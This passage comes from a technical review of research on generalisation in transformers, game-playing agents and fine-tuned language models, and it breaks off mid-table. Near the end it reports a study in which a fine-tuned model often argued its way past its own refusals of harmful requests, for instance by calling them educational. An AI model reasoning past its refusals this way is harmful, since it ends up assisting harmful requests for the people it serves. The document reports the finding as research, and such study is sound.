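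Huang and colleagues proved that if a task has such a program, an idealised learner will eventually extend to longer inputs. This learner picks about the simplest transformer that perfectly fits every input up to half of some maximum length. Once the maximum is large enough, that transformer is also right on every input up to the full length. The theorem does not cover ordinary training on a sample of the data, so they tested the prediction by training real transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and evaluating them on lengths from 101 to 150.

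The prediction held across 8 algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages. Copying a string was easy when no symbol occurred twice and hard when symbols repeated. A transformer can copy by finding the current symbol in the original and writing the symbol after it, but a repeated symbol has several matches. The transformers also failed on a language where they only had to find the most recent symbol that was not an *e*.

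Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, then worked out exactly which finite-state tasks have a C-RASP program and gave an efficient way to check any given task. They trained transformers on 125 such tasks with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on tasks with a program but collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. These results are for the best of several training runs, so they show what transformers can learn, not what they usually learn. It is hard to tell by eye which tasks have a program. For example, the task for strings built from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa* has one, but the task for strings built from *ab* and *aabb* does not.

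Scale seems to matter less than the task. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could sometimes add 60-digit ones. Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success for tasks that have a C-RASP program. Addition has none, but the theorem does not rule out a mere doubling of length for such tasks.

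Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can work out how long the training examples need to be for C-RASP programs in general, even if the learner sees every string up to the chosen length. For transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits, as real ones do, a sufficient length does exist, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces this to polynomial growth by measuring strings in a compressed form. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) argues that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. The experiments needed much shorter examples than worst-case results like these suggest, and training on 50 symbols was often plenty.

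A task that has no C-RASP program can gain one if the model writes out its reasoning. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for parity that alternates between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare the number of words written with the number of ones.

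But written reasoning does not remove every limit. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a fixed vocabulary, any task a C-RASP program can solve by writing out steps is still in TC⁰, roughly the class of problems that a fixed-depth circuit can solve by counting. Evaluating a long logical formula is probably outside that class. In their experiments, transformers trained from scratch to reason in writing failed to generalise to longer cases of parity, formula evaluation and tracking reordered objects.

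The format of the reasoning mattered considerably. Giving each position a unique label helped the model find its place again. Recording changes instead of values also helped. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and switches back and forth between 0 and 1. To find its current value from a list of past values, the model has to locate the latest entry, which transformers do unreliably on long inputs. If the list instead records each change as "0 to 1" or "1 to 0", the model can count both kinds, and the variable is 1 exactly when there are more of the first. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with both techniques and a supply of labels that grows with the problem, transformers can in principle learn to carry out any computation in a way that extends to longer cases.

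Another option is to keep each segment of reasoning short. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes Sudoku experiments in which the model regularly summarised its work and continued from the summary. The total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude, but each segment was about as long as those in training.

A model can also learn to handle longer inputs from a related task. Cai and Lee (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers jointly on pairs of tasks in arithmetic, string editing and maze navigation, and found that this ability could carry over from one task to the other. The transfer was associated with the two tasks using the same parts of the transformer's attention. Pretrained language models showed a similar effect, so training on a broad range of tasks may extend what a model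 can handle in ways that single-task experiments miss.

### What success at many goals implies

Unlike computing parity or a sum, acting changes an agent's situation, so an agent that can reach many different goals has presumably learned something about what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that, under their assumptions, any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training.

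The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe the state fully. The probability *P* of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a* depends only on *s* and *a* and never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

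The proof works by offering the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it 30% of the time, and that the agent has to return to the door and push it 100 times. It can aim either for at most *r* openings or for more than *r*. When *r* is 10, a competent agent bets on more than 10, and when *r* is 50 it bets on at most 50. It should switch near 30, the median number of openings. Someone who watches which bet the agent chooses as *r* rises can therefore read off the probability of about 30% from its behaviour alone. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment. An agent that isn't perfect may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. The error is at most

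$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where *P̂* is the estimate. For *P* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the bound is about 0.07, and for *n* = 10,001 it is about 0.007.

The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next step while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work.

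Near-optimal success on every goal is a demanding requirement, and the researchers also tested agents that did not meet it. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound uninformative, but a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

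The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in such a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. A gigantic table with the right action for every goal and history would also meet its conditions, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an agent has memorised or generalised internally. It also assumes the agent is competent and leaves open which kinds of training produce that competence. The requirement of full observation may matter less than it first seemed, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state.

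For the question of reach, the theorem's most important restriction is that the goals are new but the environment stays the same. If the door's hinges rust and it opens only 5% of the time, the agent's model is wrong, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that the agent will notice or adapt. Richens and colleagues argue that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. If a lamp and a warning light always come on together, an agent can predict both perfectly without learning whether one controls the other, and this is enough for any goal in the original environment. If someone then cuts the wire between them, the agent needs to know which one was in control. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model, which includes this kind of knowledge.

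### What reach depends on

In these cases, how far a learned procedure extends depends first on what varied in training. The modulus and the door's hinges never changed, so both could end up as fixed parts of what the system learned. If a network were trained on many moduli, with the modulus as an input, training would at least favour a procedure that uses it.

For new combinations, each part must also be available at the point where the procedure uses it. Comparison succeeded because one stored copy of a fact was enough for every use, whereas composition needed a second copy that training had not created. Looping the layers helps because it lets the network reuse the same copy. For longer inputs, the network needs a computation that stays the same as the input grows, such as the parity network's repeated step or a transformer's comparison of counts. Whether such a computation exists depends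 on the task and the architecture, and for transformers also on how they write out their reasoning. Even if one exists, training may not find it. With too little data or large starting weights, the parity network kept using its tree of memorised strings.

There is less evidence on new domains. The closest case so far is Kirsch and colleagues' transformer, which generalised from pictures of digits to pictures of clothing, but the form of the task stayed the same.

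## Game-playing agents tested on levels they have not seen

When a program generates a game's levels, researchers can train an agent on any number of them and then test it on new ones. Such tests mostly cover the simplest kind of unseen situation, a new level drawn from the training distribution. Even so, agents have often needed thousands of training levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

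### From 100 levels to 2 million

The best-known measurements come from CoinRun, a game that Cobbe and colleagues designed for the same study as their mazes. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a single coin at the right end. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and only the coin brings a reward. Nine agents trained for the same number of steps, eight on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and the ninth on a new level in every attempt, about 2 million in all. At that rate, an agent played each level roughly 20,000 times if it had 100 levels and about 125 times if it had 16,000.

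The researchers ran the whole experiment with two image networks, a simple one with three layers and a deeper one. The table gives the percentage of levels completed for some of the training sets:

| Training levels | Simple network, training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
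| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

In CoinRun, the simple network still scored slightly lower on new levels than on its training levels after training on 16,000. The gap narrowed partly because its training score fell by 10 points. The deeper network did no better than the simple one on new levels when both trained on 100 levels, but it did far better when both trained on 500. Agents needed more varied training levels for mazes than for CoinRun. The gap between training mazes and new ones was 24 points with 1,000 training mazes and about 1 point with 64,000, and it disappeared at 128,000.

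Cobbe and colleagues also tried to improve generalisation from a fixed set of 500 CoinRun levels. Weight penalties, dropout and covering parts of the image with coloured blocks all helped. Making the agent's actions more random helped more than any of these, whether the researchers replaced some of its moves with random ones or rewarded it for varying its choices.

### Sixteen games, and why training scores can rise

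One game could be a special case, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games, each with its own level generator. The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels.

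Larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, while the simple three-layer network hardly learned. The largest network generalised better than the standard one, even though it had about 16 times as many weights and so more room to store its 500 training levels.

In many of the games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The earlier study has exact figures for a harder version of CoinRun, in which the agent has to collect several coins scattered over platforms while avoiding monsters:

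| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. A large set contains levels of every difficulty, and skills learned on the easy ones help the agent with the hard ones. This matters more for an agent than for an image classifier, because an agent that never reaches a coin gets no reward to learn from, whereas a classifier receives the correct label for every hard picture. On this account, an agent with 100 levels can learn each one separately. An agent with 1,600 has too many to learn that way, and the skills that apply across levels are still weak. With enough levels, those skills raise the score on all of them.

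Neither study tested the explanation separately, but an experiment with a Frogger-like game in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* supports it. Agents trained only on the hardest generated levels learned nothing in 40 million steps. When the levels started easy and became harder as the agents won, the agents later won 57% of new levels at the hardest setting.

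The number of levels an agent needs also depends on how it makes decisions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares Skipper, an agent that plans a route through intermediate checkpoints, with an ordinary agent that does not plan. The ordinary agent generalised about as well as Skipper only when it was given a new task on every attempt.

### Progress through a fixed sequence

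Many older game benchmarks always present the same levels in the same order. To imitate this, the Procgen researchers gave agents a fixed sequence of levels. Every attempt started at the first level, the agent moved on when it completed a level, and any failure ended the attempt. In most games the agents learned to complete the first several levels, but they rarely got past the twentieth.

The researchers then put the levels in random order, and performance collapsed. The agents had learned almost nothing about the wider set of levels, even though their training scores had risen steadily. The sequence could in principle continue for ever, but an agent that kept failing on level 8 never saw level 9, so the agents had practised on only a handful of levels. The size of a game is therefore a poor measure of task diversity if the agent sees only a small part of the game.

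### Why acting is harder than classifying

An agent that has trained on a limited set of levels can't be sure how a new level works. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that this uncertainty has a different effect on acting than on classification. Their main example is a guessing game in which the agent names the item of clothing in a picture. It loses one point for each wrong answer and guesses again at the same picture until it is right.

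On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the correct label at once, and an agent can learn to do this perfectly. Suppose it then meets a new picture that, judging from its training, is a T-shirt with probability 70% and a coat with probability 30%. If it could guess only once, as in ordinary classification, "T-shirt" would be the best answer. But standard training produces a fixed response to each picture, so if the picture shows a coat, the agent answers "T-shirt" again and again. If the game stops after 20 guesses, the average costs of some possible strategies are:

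| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "T-shirt" | 6 |
| Guess at random, "T-shirt" 70% of the time | 1.0 |
| Guess at random, "T-shirt" 60% of the time | 0.92 |
| Guess "T-shirt", then "coat" | 0.3 |

The last strategy, process of elimination, is the best, but it requires the agent to remember its earlier guess. Without memory, the agent does best to guess at random. Ghosh and colleagues show that it should then choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of how likely the label is:

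$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(y \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the picture and *y* a label. The square roots of 0.7 and 0.3 are 0.84 and 0.55, so "T-shirt" gets a share of about 60%. In tests of the game with real pictures, agents that guessed at random after a mistake and agents that worked by elimination both did better on new pictures than the standard agent, although all three kinds had done equally well in training.

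The general argument treats the agent as if it had entered one of many possible worlds without knowing which. All of these worlds agree with the training levels, but they differ elsewhere. If *D* stands for what the agent saw in training and *J_M*(π) for the average reward of policy π in world *M*, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The policy that maximises this average need not be the best in any single world. In another of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or follow a hand-drawn map, which always works if the robot reads it correctly. In every training zoo the map is better, so the robot learns to use it. In a new zoo, looking through the windows is the better choice if the robot would misread more than 5% of new maps, even though reading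 the map correctly would be better still.

The same problem arises for a maze agent that sees the whole maze from above. *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021) describes how such an agent can walk into a wall, see the same picture and make the same move again. A better agent would treat the failed move as evidence that the way is blocked and try a different one.

Random actions can break such a loop, which may be why they helped so much in CoinRun. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that adding the same kind of randomness everywhere can still do very badly, because an agent should vary its actions only where it is unsure. They therefore trained four policies on different random selections of the training levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them so that any action favoured by at least one policy stayed available. With 200 training levels, the combination beat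 a standard agent on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. On mazes with only 50 training levels, the standard agent's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its random starting policy.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure*, trained agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games. Each agent was tested both by sampling, which chooses actions at random according to the agent's learned probabilities, and by always taking the most probable action. On new levels of a mining game, agents scored 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 when always taking the most probable action, while completely random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that agents that always take the most probable action repeat failing routes that random play would eventually leave, but did not isolate the cause. The effect varied by game, and always taking the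 most probable action was better in Fruitbot.

Keshari also shows why a comparison with random play matters. In Heist, where the player collects keys to open locks, longer training with more parallel copies of the game raised the average score on training levels to 6.94, against 3.54 for random play. On new levels, the agents scored 3.00 and random play scored 3.15, so what the agents learned on the training levels gave no measurable help on others. Random play also scored 3.28 out of 10 in an easy version of CoinRun, so the 67% that agents reached after training on 100 levels in the original experiment is probably less impressive than it looks.

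An agent may also need practice at recovering from mistakes. Song (2025), in *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize*, trained agents to find their way through four simulated buildings, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating shortest routes. The imitators did better on routes they had practised, but the reinforcement-learning agents did better on new routes, both in the same buildings and in 14 new ones. In the familiar buildings, they reached 97% of new destinations. Doubling the number of example routes made the imitators' paths nearly as direct as those of the reinforcement-learning agents, but the imitators still reached their destinations less often.

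Song proposes that reinforcement learning lets an agent combine pieces of earlier routes, including failed ones. A simpler explanation may be that the imitators had seen only perfect routes, so they never learned what to do after a wrong turn. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and the reinforcement-learning agents also gathered new experience throughout training. Both kinds of agent did better in new buildings when trained in four buildings instead of one, but worse on new routes in the buildings they had trained in.

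### Overfitting to the generator

An agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels performs as well on new levels from the same generator as on old ones, but it can still depend on features that all of those levels share. For instance, CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent never practises with the coin anywhere else, however many levels it plays.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* tested this by training agents on a new generated level in every attempt and then giving them five levels that people had designed. The table covers the agent that did best on hard generated levels in each game. Scores are percentages of the maximum possible:

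| Game | New generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

The generators could produce about 10⁸ different levels at the easiest setting and 10²⁴ at the hardest, but these apparently didn't cover enough of what human designers do. In Frogs, the agents never won a human-designed level. Solarfox had the best result, but it comes from a single training run and may partly reflect luck. Goddard and colleagues found the same pattern in regression, where adding tasks from a narrow region did not help a network on tasks outside that region.

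### Adaptive Agent and its 25 billion tasks

DeepMind responded to this problem by varying the rules and goals as well as the layout. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates both the terrain and the games played on it. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues extended XLand and trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in it. AdA was the high point of early attempts to build a general agent by reinforcement learning in one vast set of tasks.

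Each task has a goal and a set of rules about objects. One rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. The program can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent has to experiment. A wrong combination can use up an object the agent needs. After 10 to 40 seconds the task starts again, but AdA remembers the previous tries. Training tasks allowed one to six tries. Through in-context learning, AdA can therefore use the result of one action to choose the next, as Ghosh and colleagues recommend.

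The training pool contained 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so a selection method chose tasks at the edge of the agent's ability throughout training. This worked much better than choosing tasks evenly from the pool. AdA also needed a transformer or a similar memory to use information from earlier tries, and it began training by copying a smaller agent.

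The researchers tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, and on over 80% of them it improved with more tries. They also designed 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with human players. AdA and the humans improved at a similar rate over repeated tries, although the humans reported a delay in the controls that may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, AdA first tried different pairs of objects, then found the right pair and collected it more efficiently on later tries.

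AdA failed at some tasks that humans could solve. One required the player to use an object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever occurs in XLand. When AdA was trained with up to six tries, it stopped improving after about 13 tries. Training with up to 24 tries and a longer memory let it improve over more than half an hour of play.

Bauer and colleagues also trained agents on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. The pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results on new tasks, particularly for larger networks and on the tasks where agents did worst. Agents therefore still gained from variety at a scale far beyond CoinRun's 16,000 levels, although the task and level counts aren't comparable. The 25 billion tasks come from only 550,000 worlds and games, and many of them presumably have much in common. The hand-made tasks also used XLand's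 own objects and rules, so the results show how well AdA adapts within XLand rather than in other games.

### Training on many different games

Other researchers have sought more variety by using many existing games. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to imitate 40,000 hours of online video from more than 1,000 games. They used videos in which an on-screen picture of the controller shows which buttons the player presses, and hid that picture from the agent during training. The agent did about as well in games with generated levels as in games with fixed levels, which it might have memorised from the videos. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because only two of the ten test games are described as having generated levels and the agent made just 15 attempts at each game.

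To test whether the training helps with an unfamiliar game, Magne and colleagues left one game out of it, then trained the agent further on a limited amount of video from that game. They compared it with a network of the same design trained only on that game. Averaged across different amounts of video, the broadly trained agent completed 10% more tasks in relative terms. With 30 hours of video, the gain reached 52% on one type of task. Broad training therefore made the new game easier to learn, but this test doesn't show whether the agent could have played it without further training.

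*Game-TARS* (2025) tested a different game agent without such training and reports good results in browser games, the shooter *Doom* and 3D navigation tasks, all new to the agent. The browser-game results for this agent and for the language model GPT-5 are the best of at least five runs, so they are weak evidence of how reliably either plays.

### When variety gets in the way of further learning

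Most of these agents stopped learning before the test. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep updating their weights as their tasks change. They built Banyan, a grid world in which an agent has to make a goal object by transforming and combining other objects. The agent sees the whole grid and the goal, but has to learn the steps for making the object by trying them.

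Banyan's tasks vary along three separate axes:

- **Layout:** where the walls and objects are.
- **Recipe structure:** how many steps a recipe has, and which results feed into later steps.
- **Objects:** which items fill the places in the recipe.

The rules for combining any two objects never change. The order of steps can therefore stay the same when the objects are new, but a new recipe structure requires a different order.

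In the first experiments, the agent trained on one set of tasks and then moved to a second. Seth and colleagues measured the change in its success rate at the switch:

$$\Delta = S_{\text{start of second set}} - S_{\text{end of first set}}$$

When the first set of tasks had little variety, success fell sharply at the switch to the second. As variety grew along any of the three axes, Δ approached zero, so the agent started the new tasks at about the level it had reached on the old ones. Greater variety in recipe structure also helped it keep or improve its performance on the first set while it trained on the second. Variety had similar benefits in a different game, where the agent pushes objects by bumping into them.

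Agents then worked through ten sets of tasks in a row. Each set combined *n* layouts with *n* recipe structures, so *n* = 16 gave 256 combinations and *n* = 256 gave 65,536. With *n* = 16, success at the end of a set rose from 69% on the first to 94% on the tenth. With *n* = 256, success hardly dropped when the agent switched to a new set, but success at the end of a set rose only from 79% on the third to 81% on the tenth. Final success fell steadily as *n* increased beyond 16.

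The agent with the most variety still learned something after the first set. Its success on that set rose from 77% to 93% while it trained only on the other nine. Seth and colleagues conclude that further training made the agent better at handling what the sets had in common but did little to fit it to each new set. They suggest that early training may have a lasting influence on what the agent can learn later, but they haven't tested this.

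The result resembles that of the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, in which a network trained on enough tasks kept a general solution even though it could have fitted those tasks more closely. A general solution helps an agent that can't learn any more, but is a disadvantage if the agent could still adapt to its new tasks.

Larger networks, a transformer memory and three continual-learning methods did not restore the improvement at high variety. The same pattern appeared in Kinetix, a physics game with a wide range of generated tasks, although success rates there were lower throughout. Most of the long experiments used only three training runs per setting. The researchers tried each remedy separately, so a combination might work. They also note that much larger networks could behave differently.

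## Language-model agents tested outside their training tasks

A language model acts as an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes. For example, the model might write "search for a red kettle", and an online shop returns a page of results as text, which the model reads before choosing its next action. Pretraining has usually taught the model something about shops, kitchens and puzzles, so it may complete some tasks in an environment where it has never trained. Further training can add to or remove these abilities, so researchers compare a trained model with its earlier version.

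### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a change of rules

Researchers often summarise the evidence by saying that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. The phrase comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which describes two tasks whose rules changed after training, though the prompt always stated the current rule.

The first task was a card game. The model saw four cards and had to write an arithmetic expression that equals 24, using each card's number exactly once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. With a king, a jack and two fives, 5 × 5 − 10 ÷ 10 is a solution under the training rule, but under the test rule the model needs a different one, such as 13 + 11 + 5 − 5.

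In the second task, the model followed written directions through city streets, using landmarks to decide where to turn. During training it chose among compass directions such as "northeast", but in the test it had to choose among relative directions such as "slightly right".

Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model briefly on each task. From that starting point they either continued fine-tuning or switched to reinforcement learning, with equal computation. The table shows results under the new rules, as the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of single navigation steps that were correct:

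| Task | Starting model | More fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, shown in pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown in pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The effect has the same direction in every row, but its size is harder to interpret. A model that keeps answering "northeast" when that is no longer an available action scores close to zero even if northeast is the right direction, which probably explains much of the collapse in navigation. In the card game, reinforcement learning added only about 3 points, and the model still failed at least 85% of the time. The gains were larger when the rules stayed the same and only the scenery changed. After training on routes in New York, reinforcement learning raised the score on routes in other cities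 from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more fine-tuning lowered it to 11.1%.

Reinforcement learning also depended on the fine-tuning before it. Without that stage, the model's responses to the card game were long and rambling and earned no reward, and every run failed. Reinforcement learning also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a model with far too much fine-tuning.

Chu and colleagues' fine-tuning examples did not include long written reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that fine-tuning can generalise well when the examples include such reasoning and the model is trained on them several times. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 20,480 maths problems. A larger model had written the solutions, including false starts and checks, and the researchers kept only those with correct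 final answers.

After one pass through the training data, which contained only maths, the model was much better at maths but had gained little on other subjects and had got worse at some tasks, as earlier studies had found. With further passes, many of its scores outside maths dipped, recovered and then rose above the starting level. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

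Repetition mattered more than the number of different examples. With the same number and size of training steps, eight passes over about 2,500 examples led to a GPQA score of 59.9%, against 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which 128 passes over 400 examples beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on maths and science tests. The improvement levelled off only once the model had fully memorised its examples, so memorising them did not stop it from learning something general.

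The model seems to have learned partly a way of working, such as trying an approach, checking it and going back. Ren and colleagues also trained it on Countdown, a number game much like Chu and colleagues' card game. Training on 20,000 games with written reasoning raised its score on a standard maths test from 77.8% to 91.5%. Training on real maths problems, with the exploratory reasoning cut out of the solutions, raised it only to 82.4%.

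These gains depended on the data and the model. Fine-tuning on short human-written solutions of mixed quality cut the programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the good data, and apparently copied the length of the reasoning but not its substance. Correct solutions also differ in how useful they are for training. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, compared solutions to the same problems by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave a lower training loss but worse results on reasoning tests, because the trained models learned to explore redundant branches. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the data as the problem, and proposes filtering it to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning in models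 that handle images.

Ren and colleagues compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model, questions and number of updates, and found that fine-tuning did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that fine-tuning is better in general, since the two methods used different amounts of computation and reinforcement learning is sensitive to the design of the reward. They also found that the fine-tuned model's new habits had an unwanted effect on how it handled harmful requests. It often reasoned its way past its own refusal, for example by deciding that the request was educational. Such self-justification appeared in 67% of its responses, compared with 6% before training.

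Ren and colleagues' results show that imitation isn't limited to memorising. How far its effects extend depends heavily on what the examples contain and how thoroughly the model has learned them. The results don't show that a fine-tuned model would have passed Chu and colleagues' tests, because Ren and colleagues did not change the rules of a task after training.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

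A model can improve after reinforcement learning because it has learned to do something new, or because it now does reliably what it previously did only occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers let the model try each problem *k* times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving the problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

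A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in 128 attempts about 93% of the time. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, the original model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts, *k*, grows.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on maths, programming and image-based problems, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at each problem on one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

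Suppose a model solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model now always uses the approach that suits A. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts falls from about 96% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school maths problems, the original model solved 25 only rarely, but for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. They also found that the trained models' reasoning was already among the outputs the original models were likely to produce. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

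Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give a mathematical argument for the same conclusion. This kind of training usually rewards correct answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best possible result under that objective multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor *a*, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If *Q* is the original chance of answering a question correctly, the new chance is

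$$Q_{\text{new}} = \frac{aQ}{1 - Q + aQ}, \qquad a = e^{1/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. If *a* is 100, a 1% chance becomes about 50%, but a 0.01% chance becomes only 1%, and zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, but long solutions can come very close. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

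The formula treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Practice on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly could therefore improve its chances on others that it almost never gets right, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

Ni and colleagues also tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. The models learned two operations on strings of five characters, one that replaced every character according to a fixed table and one that moved the first character to the end. Pretraining included each operation applied twice, but never one followed by the other. The models scored 0% on the mixed sequence, and reinforcement learning on that task did not help. When mixed sequences made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, the models scored 75% before reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning raised the score by up to 10 points.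 Reinforcement learning did help other models that started at 0%. These models had seen only two-step and three-step problems, and reinforcement learning on single steps raised their single-step score by 6 points, presumably because they had already learned each step from the longer problems.

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can build new skills comes from *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR conference as *From Atomic to Composite*. The researchers invented biographies so that no model could have seen the facts before. They trained the model on some of the facts and gave it others only in the prompt. A combined question required both kinds. For instance, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor, the model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt and recall the partner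 and the occupation from training.

They fine-tuned one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model directly on combined questions. A second copy learned the two skills separately, answering some questions from memory and others from the prompt. The table gives the percentage of combined questions each copy then answered correctly:

| Fine-tuned on | Familiar chains of relations, new people | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a relation absent from all training questions |
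|---|---|---|---|
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
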